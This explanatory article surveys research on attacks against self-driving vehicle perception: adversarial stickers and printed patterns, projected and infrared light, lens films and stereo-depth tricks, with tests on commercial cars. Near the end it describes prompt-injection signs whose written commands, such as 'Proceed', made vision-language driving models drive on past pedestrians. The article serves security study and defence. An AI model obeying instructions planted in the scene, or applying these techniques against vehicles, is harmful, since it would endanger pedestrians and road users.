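# Attacks on autonomous vehicles, from fooling cameras to falsifying several sensors, and what they mean for defense

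## What a self-driving vehicle senses and where an attacker can interfere

A self-driving vehicle measures its surroundings with cameras, lasers, radar and other sensors, and its software uses those measurements to steer and brake. The measurements depend on signals from outside the vehicle, so a person who can alter those signals may be able to change how it drives. Researchers have made recognition software miss stop signs by putting stickers on them. They have also sent false laser pulses, radar echoes and satellite signals into the sensors.

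Attacks on autonomous vehicles have developed in a more mixed order than the common account, in which they moved from images to sensors and from one sensor to several at once. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies, describes an evolution from exploits of single sensors to attacks that cross several. (*SoK* stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of security research survey; two more surveys in this section carry the same label.) But it includes only papers from 2019 onward, and by then other researchers had already forged satellite signals and laser echoes. Work on fooling cameras has also continued alongside these other attacks.

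### One pedestrian, from sensor to brakes

A self-driving vehicle usually passes sensor data through a chain of programs called the driving stack. Perception finds and labels objects, lanes and signs. Localization estimates where the vehicle is and which way it points. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and control turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking.

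A fatal accident gives an unusually full record of this chain at work. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed from the vehicle's data how the software had labeled her and where it expected her to go:

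| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Left lane and standing still, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
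| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system reported no sensor failure. The problem began with the software's labeling of a woman crossing the road, whom it never labeled a "pedestrian". The software predicted an object's movement from its track, the record of where it had been, and from its label, which supplied a typical goal. For example, it expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the track. It gave an object labeled "other" no goal, so it treated that object as stationary. As the woman's label changed, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or about to travel up the next lane.

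The planning software acted on those predictions. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, her predicted path was in the SUV's lane and that maneuver was no longer possible. Uber had set the software to hold back the brakes for one second in an emergency because the company worried about false alarms. After that second, the strongest braking the software allowed could not have prevented the collision, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gently. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

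The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road and the system while distracted by a cell phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the object's label changes.

An attack can spread through the system the same way this error did. In the standard design, as Khan and colleagues put it, each module relies on the correctness of its predecessor's output. The prediction module could not detect that the "bicycle" was a woman on foot, and the planning module could not detect that the prediction rested on a track a tenth of a second old. An attacker who gets one false entry into an early stage can therefore rely on the later stages to act on it.

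Some newer systems replace much of the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into a path or a steering command. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces how errors spread through the driving stack in 121 papers, but it leaves out these end-to-end systems. Its findings apply to the modular chain and may not carry over to end-to-end systems.

### What each sensor measures

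A camera records a flat image, and a neural network detects objects, signs and the color of traffic lights in it. The image shows fine detail, but software has to infer distance from it. Cameras work badly in low light, and an attacker can mislead the network with an adversarial pattern, a design computed to cause recognition errors.

LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their return to build a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points that traces the surfaces around the vehicle. The unit on the roof of the Tempe SUV had a range of over 100 meters in every direction. Fog, heavy rain and snow degrade the measurement. A pulse from another laser can register as an echo if it resembles the sensor's own and arrives at the right moment.

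Radar measures distance using reflected radio waves, as LiDAR does with light, and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. It keeps working in fog and rain, but its much coarser resolution makes it poor at identifying objects. An attacker can add false echoes with a transmitter that imitates the radar's waveform.

Ultrasonic sensors time the echo of sound too high for people to hear. The Tempe SUV had twelve of them, with a range of 5 meters, mainly for parking, lane changes and picking up passengers. Ultrasound from another source can drown out the echo. *Survey of Navigational Perception Sensors' Security in Autonomous Vehicles* (Solanki, Al Amiri and colleagues, 2025) includes these cheap short-range devices among the sensors at risk, along with cameras, LiDAR, radar and GPS.

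A GNSS receiver calculates the vehicle's position from the timing of signals from satellites, such as those of GPS. An attacker can change the calculated position by sending forged signals that match the real ones closely enough in frequency, phase and timing.

An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, which lets the vehicle keep estimating its position from the last known one when it loses satellite signals. Small errors add up because the sensor has no outside reference. Sound at the right pitch can also make the sensor's tiny moving parts vibrate, causing it to register motion that didn't occur.

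Vehicles depend on these sensors to different degrees. A car must know its position to within a lane, so it usually checks satellite or camera data against a detailed map and combines several sensors. A drone needs its inertial sensor just to stay level. Zhang and colleagues give the example of PX4, a widely used flight controller that runs its stabilizing loop 400 times a second. A false reading that would be a minor problem for a car can therefore crash a drone.

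### Three places to interfere

An attacker can change the scene by putting a sticker on a sign, a pattern on the road or an oddly shaped object on a car roof. The sensors still work properly. For example, a camera captures an accurate image of the altered sign, and the error arises in the software that interprets the image.

An attacker can instead change the signal on its way into the sensor. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK* why the hardware allows this. In every sensor, a component turns a physical stimulus into a weak voltage, which circuits amplify, filter and convert into numbers. Those numbers carry no trace of what caused them. False laser pulses succeed because they are the kind of signal a LiDAR is built to receive. Other attacks use what Xiao and colleagues call out-of-band signals, which the sensor was never meant to respond to. Some are the right kind of signal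 but too strong or at the wrong frequency, as when a laser saturates a camera's light-sensitive chip. Others are a different kind of signal, as when sound shakes a gyroscope or radio interference enters the wiring. Designers can reduce these responses with shielding and better filters, but Xiao and colleagues consider it impractical to remove them all, because they come from the materials and circuits themselves.

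Attacks on a sensor's signal are either jamming, which overwhelms the real signal with interference, or spoofing, which makes the sensor register a false signal as real. Jamming is often easier to detect because the sensor produces nonsense or nothing, while spoofed data looks like an ordinary measurement.

The remaining target is sensor fusion, the step that combines several sensors into one estimate. Fusion can happen early, using raw data or features, or late, using separate detections. It is supposed to keep one false sensor from corrupting the estimate, but this works only if enough of the other sensors are reliable and the software gives them enough weight. Xiao and colleagues cite a study by Shen and others of a system that located a car from GPS, LiDAR and inertial readings. When the LiDAR and inertial readings were both uncertain, GPS dominated the estimate, so an attacker could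 take it over at that moment by falsifying the GPS signals alone.

These categories overlap. Khan and colleagues classify projecting a fake image onto a traffic sign as signal spoofing, but it could equally be called a change to the scene, since the camera accurately records what is on the sign. How a survey classifies such attacks affects how large a shift it will find from image attacks to sensor attacks.

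### What the attacker wants and knows

In an injection attack, the vehicle perceives a pedestrian who is not there and may brake hard in traffic. In a removal attack, it fails to detect a real pedestrian. An attacker can also make the vehicle mislabel a pedestrian, misjudge the pedestrian's position or its own, or process the data so slowly that a correct detection comes too late.

Injection and removal have obvious consequences. To see what the other three can do, Zhang and colleagues ran small experiments on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives:

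- They switched the label of a nearby car between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second the tracker had dropped the original track, and with it went any prediction of where the car was heading. This is close to what Uber's software did unprovoked.
- They moved the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a meter. In one case the software then predicted that another car would accelerate toward it.
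- They held back the LiDAR data by one second, and a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR missed a vehicle 10 meters ahead.

In all three experiments, the researchers inserted the error directly into the data. The results show what such an error would do, but not how reliably anyone could produce it on a road.

How hard an attack is also depends on what the attacker must know beforehand. A white-box attacker knows the target fully, down to the weights of its neural network. A gray-box attacker knows part of it, such as the network's design but not its weights, and a black-box attacker knows only its inputs and outputs. A black-box attacker may build the attack against a similar model and hope it also works on the target.

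Studies apply the labels "white-box" and "black-box" to different things. Xiao and colleagues use them for knowledge of the sensor. Blinding a camera with a laser counts as black-box, since every optical sensor saturates, while shaking a gyroscope counts as white-box, since the attacker needs its resonant frequency. Neither label, used this way, covers knowledge of the driving software. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has the complete camera model, perhaps downloaded from a public repository, but no access to anything else in the vehicle, which makes the attack white-box for the model and gray-box for the car. Some attacks assume access that an attacker may not have. Zhang and colleagues doubt one GPS attack because it requires the victim's own LiDAR data, which a remote attacker is unlikely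 to have.

### Why a fooled model is not yet a changed drive

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of frames or trials in which the attack had its intended effect. If the intended effect is that the detector misses a sign in a given frame, the vehicle can still drive normally even when the success rate is high.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that fooling a detector does not necessarily make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size stop signs carrying published adversarial patterns, filmed them from 45 meters down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective pattern fooled its detector about 71% of the time. Yet the car never ran the stop sign in ten runs for each pattern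 at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph, because the misses did not come at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 meters to stop, and between 15 and 20 meters one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker registered it in time. Stop-sign attacks can still cause violations. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns around the car's braking distance and the rest of its driving system, violations rose by around 70%.

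Other parts of the vehicle can override a fooled model. Wong and colleagues placed printed patterns in a driving simulator and tested three publicly available driving programs. Patterns meant to stop the car often worked across programs. Patterns meant to steer it off course were less successful, because some programs run the model's output through a separate controller or a GPS rule. Two of the programs ignore the model's proposed path if it points too far from the next GPS waypoint, and steer for the waypoint instead. The attacker in this study could not tamper with the GPS. An attacker who could would also be attacking the safeguard, which is a good reason to take combined attacks seriously even while they are rare.

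Results like these require a closed-loop test, in which the attacked software drives a real or simulated vehicle. A recording does not change in response to the software's decisions, so *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end systems, uses closed-loop simulation. Each steering decision changes what the sensors measure next, but this feedback does not always protect the car. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), which tests driving models that also process language, small early deviations can build up into later failures. A success rate measured frame by frame can therefore understate the danger as well as overstate it. Sensor fusion has been tested even less. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues examined, researchers had tried only four against a system that combines sensors.

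## Printed and projected patterns that fool camera recognition

The pattern on an altered stop sign can look like noise or graffiti, but attackers calculate it using a recognition model. Researchers were fooling such models with altered image files in 2013. Making a pattern that works on a real sign seen from a moving car was harder, and in 2017 researchers disagreed about whether it was possible.

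### How an attacker computes a pattern

A recognition network takes the pixels of an image and produces a probability for each of its possible labels, such as "stop sign". The loss measures how far those probabilities are from the desired answer. During training, the desired answer is the correct label, and a program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss.

An attacker runs the same calculation with a wrong label as the desired answer, and adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. Changing one pixel slightly has almost no effect, but thousands of slight changes in the right directions can together change the label while a person sees hardly any difference.

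Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write this basic attack as a search for an altered image $x'$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert < \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $P(y_t \mid x')$ is the probability the network assigns to that label for the altered image $x'$. Raising this probability is the same as lowering the loss for the wrong label. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the altered image close to the original.

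The solution fits one exact image, which a camera on the road will never capture. The sign appears larger as the car approaches, the angle and light change, and the printer and the camera both distort the colors. Athalye and colleagues therefore introduced expectation over transformation, which looks for a pattern that works on average over many such changes:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \; - \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

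Here $t$ is one possible change in viewing conditions, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and $t(x')$ is the altered image as the camera would see it. $T$ is the range of conditions, with a probability for each, and $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over that range. The first term rewards patterns that produce the wrong label under many conditions. In the second term, $d$ measures how different the altered and original images look, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts against the pattern. The program can't compute the average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a few conditions at random and improves the pattern for those.

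Athalye and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label. Under random rotation, rescaling, shifts, lighting changes and noise, the network gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The network classified it as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and as a turtle in 2%. It labeled a baseball "espresso", as they intended, in 59% of the baseball's photographs.

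A pattern that must work under a wider range of conditions generally has to change the object more, and a camera cannot pick up very faint changes at a distance. Patterns for road signs therefore tend to be bold shapes that anyone can see, so attackers have to rely on people not finding the patterns suspicious.

### The dispute over stop signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that earlier physical tests had photographed printed images from close up, whereas a car's camera records a sign from many distances. If a pattern works at only one distance, the car will classify the sign correctly in most frames, and a simple majority vote over recent frames will remove the error.

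To test this, they altered photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on ordinary office paper and photographed the prints from two distances. At half a meter, a detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of the signs altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 meters, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the alteration made almost no difference. They then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it with the detector running. The detector rarely mislabeled the altered signs. In one run, it labeled a sign as a sports ball for only two frames.

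The three methods computed patterns for single images, without averaging over viewpoints. The experiments therefore showed only that such patterns fail as a car approaches, and left open whether better ones were possible. Lu and colleagues raised that question, and conceded that their attack on the detector needlessly targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, produced patterns that kept working when the distance changed. They averaged over computer-generated changes, as Athalye and colleagues had, and also over photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. They added a mask that confined the changes to chosen areas of the sign, since an attacker cannot alter the background, and a penalty that discouraged colors a printer could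 not reproduce. The best-known version used a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues wanted the stickers to resemble graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

The researchers tested the altered signs on two classifiers they had built, one for US signs and one for German signs plus US stop signs. For the stationary tests, they photographed the signs from 5 to 40 feet away at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the moving tests, they drove toward the signs at up to 20 mph, recorded video on a smartphone, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the speed-limit label the attacker had chosen.

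| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in the shape of graffiti lettering | US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

With error rates like these, a majority vote over frames would return the wrong label. But no car reacted to the signs, and the attack was white-box. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less carefully, the sticker attack produced the attackers' chosen label about 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one.

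The cropping led to a second objection. A classifier only has to name the sign in a picture, while a detector first has to find the sign in a full street scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu's group used data shared by Eykholt's group and reported that the stickers did not fool ordinary detectors.

By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the people who had raised the first objection, had fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), also presented physical objects that fooled them, although the patterns had to be large. Eykholt's group then extended its own method to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). In a laboratory video, YOLO failed to recognize the altered stop signs in over 85% of frames. *Seeing isn't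 Believing* (2018) reported success rates of up to 92.4% against detectors, at distances from 1 to 25 meters and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side.

These results countered Lu's claim that no pattern could work from many viewpoints. The other part of Lu's argument has held up better, because a vehicle does not act on single frames and can combine what it sees throughout its approach. In the simulated stop-sign tests described earlier, for example, the detector missed the sign in most frames and the car still stopped. Tests on commercial cars have since provided another example.

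### Testing the patterns on cars people can buy

Carmakers do not publish their recognition models, so attacks on commercial cars are usually black-box and rely on a pattern designed to fool a public model also fooling the car's. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success of this kind against a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reported a much broader test.

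Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent cars with cameras that read road signs for the driver. The four came from a list of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers to identify the cars only as C1 to C4 in the published results. C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed limits, and C2 recognizes both, for a total of five functions to attack.

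Wang, Xie and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had hidden physical signs from models other than those used to compute the pattern. Two were the detector attacks from Eykholt's group and from *Seeing isn't Believing*. The third was a 2022 attack called FTE, which its inventors had also tried on one unnamed commercial car. None of the three had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They computed each pattern on two public detectors, which made 30 combinations of attack, source model and function. They tested each combination by driving toward the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign on passing it.

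| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original study | Patterns that hid the stop sign from C1 | Patterns that hid the stop sign from C2 | Patterns that hid the speed limit from C2, C3 or C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

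Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies. Earlier results were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE, which had transferred best between research models, fooled none of the cars, while the attack that had transferred worst hid the stop sign from C2 every time.

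#### How remembering a sign changes the result

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. They parked each car, held up an ordinary sign for one to three seconds and then hid it for up to a minute. When they drove C2, C3 and C4 past the sign's former location, all three behaved as though it were still there, in every run. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed that spot.

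With this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed during the whole approach, because the car needs only one good look. An attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to detect and remember a sign, and the pattern works on each chance with probability $f$. Then:

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = f^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake sign accepted}) = 1 - (1 - f)^m$$

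The number of chances is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, divided by the distance it travels in the time it takes to remember a sign. With five chances and a pattern that works half the time, hiding succeeds in 3% of approaches and faking in 97%. Both attacks would have scored 50% if measured frame by frame. The full formula lets $f$ vary with distance, since many patterns work well from far away but badly close up.

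Wang, Xie and colleagues used it to recalculate how often the three attacks succeeded against research models that the attacker knew completely. The average success rate per frame had been 57% for the attack from Eykholt's group, 87% for *Seeing isn't Believing* and 48% for FTE. For a car with memory, the estimated rates fell to 7%, 45% and 5%. *Seeing isn't Believing* also includes a method for making a detector see a sign that is not there. Frame by frame, this method was about a third as successful as the hiding method, but with memory its estimated success rate rose to 88%, nearly twice that of hiding.

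The formula treats each chance as independent, but a pattern that has just worked will probably work again when the camera sees the same sign a moment later. The estimates are therefore rough, but memory clearly protects against hidden signs and makes fake ones more dangerous. The four cars were not tested with fake signs, so the evidence for that danger comes from research models.

#### Why two attacks worked every time

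Memory does not explain the whole result. C1 dropped the sign from memory within 20 seconds in the memory test, yet all six attacks on it failed. C2 kept stop signs in memory, which should have made them harder to hide, but it was the only car that any attack fooled. The two successful patterns must have hidden the sign from its detector throughout the approach.

Something about C2's stop-sign recognition evidently made it vulnerable to those two patterns, but only to one version of each. The pattern from Eykholt's group worked only when the researchers computed it on Faster R-CNN, and the one from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked only when they computed it on YOLO. Neither attack hid a speed-limit sign from the same car. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, used an older model design or set different accuracy targets for different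 signs, but they could not check these explanations from outside the system.

An attacker could not have predicted these two successes from published results, but could have found them as the researchers did, by renting the car and trying several patterns. The lack of generality protects road users from a single sticker that fools every car, but gives less protection to owners of a particular car model.

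The slow test speed probably favored the cars. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, while at 30 mph it takes less than 4. By the researchers' formula, the extra time gives the system many more chances to detect and store the sign, so hiding attacks might work better at normal speeds. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The estimate counts every car sold by the five brands on the list, although the researchers tested one model from each of four.

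### Patterns on roads, projected images and false distances

A pattern on the road can mislead a car without hiding any object. Lane-keeping software estimates where the lane lines are and steers between them, so a pattern that shifts the estimate can change the car's path. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and vehicles, lists a white-box attack of this kind from 2021. The attack uses patterns that look like dirt on the asphalt, and its inventors tested it on recorded highway drives and in a simulator.

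Remembering an earlier view helps less with lanes than with signs, because the software has to keep estimating the lane as the road curves. Other route information can help, as GPS did in the driving-simulator tests by Wong and colleagues.

An attacker can also project a pattern, which needs no contact with the sign and leaves nothing behind. Li and colleagues include SLAP ("short-lived adversarial perturbations"), a 2021 attack on object detectors. A projector can only add light, so it cannot darken a white letter, and daylight washes out its image. The attacker therefore has to compute a pattern from a much smaller range of colors than a printer offers. The next section covers lasers and infrared light, which also involve effects of the camera hardware. A brief projection works better for showing a fake sign than for hiding a real one. In the commercial test, three of the cars remembered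 an ordinary sign after one second, though the study did not test a projected one.

Other patterns change an object's estimated distance without changing its label. With a single camera, a network estimates distance from cues such as an object's apparent size and its position on the road. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) covered model vehicles with printed textures and caused errors of over 10 meters. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) instead put a dotted sticker on the camera to fool image recognition, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) found that a small scratch on the lens can bias the estimated distance when bright points of light are in view.

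Vehicles with stereo vision use two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the closer it is, the larger the shift. Software finds the shift by looking for the best match between the images. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, repetition makes this ambiguous. Let $C(x, k)$ be the mismatch between a point $x$ in the left image and the point $k$ pixels away in the right image. The software picks the $k$ with the smallest mismatch. If the object carries a pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels, then for any whole number $n$:

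$$C(x, k) \approx C(x, k + ns)$$

Several shifts now match about equally well, and each corresponds to a different distance. A person looking at a wire fence can have the same trouble when it is hard to tell which wire in one eye's view belongs with which in the other's.

Plain black and white stripes can make an obstacle seem much closer or farther away than it is, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), an announcement from September. Researchers there and at two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models. In one driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as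 braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

The announcement gives no success rates, and other work suggests that plain repetition does not always work. *DepthVanish* tested a simple repeated pattern on a small patch 7 meters away, and the software estimated the distance almost correctly, at 7.1 meters. Only more carefully structured patterns produced the effect. The Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, so the two results may differ because of the placement, the pattern or the software tested. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) instead computed a texture for an object's entire surface, designed to mislead both cameras from different viewpoints and make the object blend into the background.

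To counter the problem, the Florida team also changed the conventional matching software to recognize repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance, and modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns. It tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle. Rampazzi argued for correcting the matching step itself rather than training models on more examples of stripes.

### Driving models that plan from images or read text

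Researchers continued to develop visual attacks after learning to spoof LiDAR and radar. The survey by Li and colleagues lists new attacks on the visual perception of robots and vehicles from every year between 2017 and 2026. Some of the recent ones target end-to-end planners.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners in *Off the Rails*. Each starts with a fixed set of possible paths, in some cases more than 16,000, and a network scores them using the camera images. The planner follows the path with the highest score. The scores of a safe path and an unsafe one may be close, so a small change in the image can reverse their order and send the car along a completely different path.

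The researchers computed changes that pushed the chosen path toward dangerous driving: charging ahead, drifting sideways or braking abruptly. They altered only the front camera's image, by at most about 3% of the brightness range at each pixel. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives, the four planners chose paths that led to a collision in 26% to 51% of scenes. Two of the planners predict collisions and departures from the road when they score a path, but the attack still worked on them because those predictions come from the same corrupted image. None of the four had a separate geometric check on the final path.

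These figures are for a powerful attacker who knows the planner's weights and can edit the camera feed inside the car. Bouzidi and colleagues also designed patches for the backs of other vehicles, but tested those by inserting them into images.

Another group of systems uses vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacker could not see inside the models and improved the patterns by querying a model thousands of times. One pattern, on a bus shelter's advertising panel, was meant to make the car accelerate toward a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Another, on a highway billboard, was meant to make it turn right, into a concrete barrier.

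The models recommended the dangerous action in 68% to 73% of frames at the crosswalk and 76% to 82% on the highway. Without the patterns, they made inappropriate recommendations in 4% to 6% of frames. The errors lasted for six to eight sampled frames in a row, or roughly three to four seconds, which is too long for a majority vote over a few frames to filter out. Fernandez and colleagues did not report how often the car hit the pedestrian or the barrier.

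Some tests are further from an actual vehicle. *PhysPatch* (2025) tested patches against general-purpose commercial models by asking them about single driving images. It did not test models built specifically for driving, so its results are relevant to a car only if the car's software relies on a similar general-purpose model.

Models that can read are also open to an attack that older detectors were not. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put written commands on signs within view of the camera. The model may treat the words as an instruction, just as a chatbot can follow a command hidden in a web page. Wording alone was not always enough. DriveLM, a driving system that reasons through questions about the scene, correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed". After the researchers changed the sign's colors, the same word made it drive on.

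Burbano and colleagues therefore searched for the sign's wording and appearance together, and tested candidates on many images so that the sign would also work in new scenes. The signs succeeded in 81.8% of cases against DriveLM and 72.8% against a simulated drone choosing a place to land. On a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded at least 87% of the time. The attacker needed to know the model's task and standing instructions, but did not need access to its weights. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so an attacker could choose a language that fewer bystanders would understand.

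Text in the scene can do harm by delaying a model's decision, even without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) looks for words that make a robot's model reason for longer than necessary. In a moving vehicle, the right answer could then arrive too late to act on.

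## Light, sound and radio interference aimed at the camera

An attacker can interfere with the camera itself, rather than alter what it looks at, so that the image no longer matches the scene. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* puts such attacks in a separate category.

A camera forms an image in several steps, and researchers have found an attack on each one. The lens focuses light through a filter onto a chip of light-sensitive pixels, which collect it for a set exposure time. Some cameras also have a stabilizer that moves the lens or the chip to cancel out shaking. Circuits then turn the collected light into numbers, and a processor may merge several exposures into one picture.

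The crudest attack is to shine a bright light into the lens, as Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues did in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015). *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) describes the effect as temporary blindness. Blinding degrades the image and may hide a pedestrian, but the attacker can't choose what the software detects instead. A targeted attack produces a particular false object or label, and usually requires more knowledge of the camera or more precise timing and aim.

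### Film over the lens and reflections inside it

In what they call a perspective-shift attack, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich shifted a sensor's whole view to one side by covering it with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. According to the abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), they tested the attack on cameras and LiDAR, both in a laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. A 20° shift was enough to disrupt both camera-based lane detection and LiDAR odometry, which estimates the vehicle's movement by comparing successive scans. These errors could send the vehicle into the opposite lane.

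The object detectors' confidence scores stayed almost the same, because the objects still looked normal and only their positions were wrong. A safeguard that relies on a drop in detection confidence would therefore miss the attack. With a 20° shift, a car 20 meters straight ahead appears about 7 meters to the side, or roughly two lane widths.

Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the vehicle to apply the film. However, the sensors are within reach from outside, and few owners inspect them. The Munich team proposes looking for optical traces of the film and checking whether the scene makes sense. Comparing the camera with the LiDAR should expose film on one of them, but it might not help if the attacker covers both, since the two views could then shift by the same angle.

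*GhostImage* (2020) used a projector instead, without touching the camera. A projector cannot project a picture directly into a camera, because the lens focuses the projector's light onto a small part of the image. But some of that light bounces between the surfaces of the lens and lands elsewhere on the image sensor as lens flare. *GhostImage* shaped the light so that the flare formed a picture. It also used automatic exposure, which darkens the rest of the scene when a bright light enters the lens. The detector YOLOv3 labeled one of these pictures a stop sign.

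This attack is targeted, but the flare has low resolution, so the attack works better when the attacker knows the recognition model and computes a pattern for it. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) uses the same two effects to create false objects and alter real ones. Lens coatings weaken flare but do not eliminate it.

### Infrared light and the filter that blocks it

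Camera chips respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A filter in front of the chip can block this light, but designers may leave the filter out so the camera works better in the dark.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked cameras without an infrared-blocking filter by mounting a spinning infrared display in front of a traffic sign. As the display turns, its lights trace a disk or a pair of wedges. The camera records a bright magenta-edged shape, while a person sees no light. The attacker can switch the lights on remotely to target a particular vehicle. With the lights off and the display still spinning, the two main classifiers in the study recognized the signs correctly in almost every frame.

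The team filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from 5, 10, 15 and 20 meters, and counted the share of frames that each classifier got wrong. One classifier got the stop sign wrong in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance, and the other in 41% to 100%, depending on the distance. The speed-limit sign was harder to disguise at 5 meters, where both classifiers got at most 17% of frames wrong, but from farther away they got 41% to 100% wrong.

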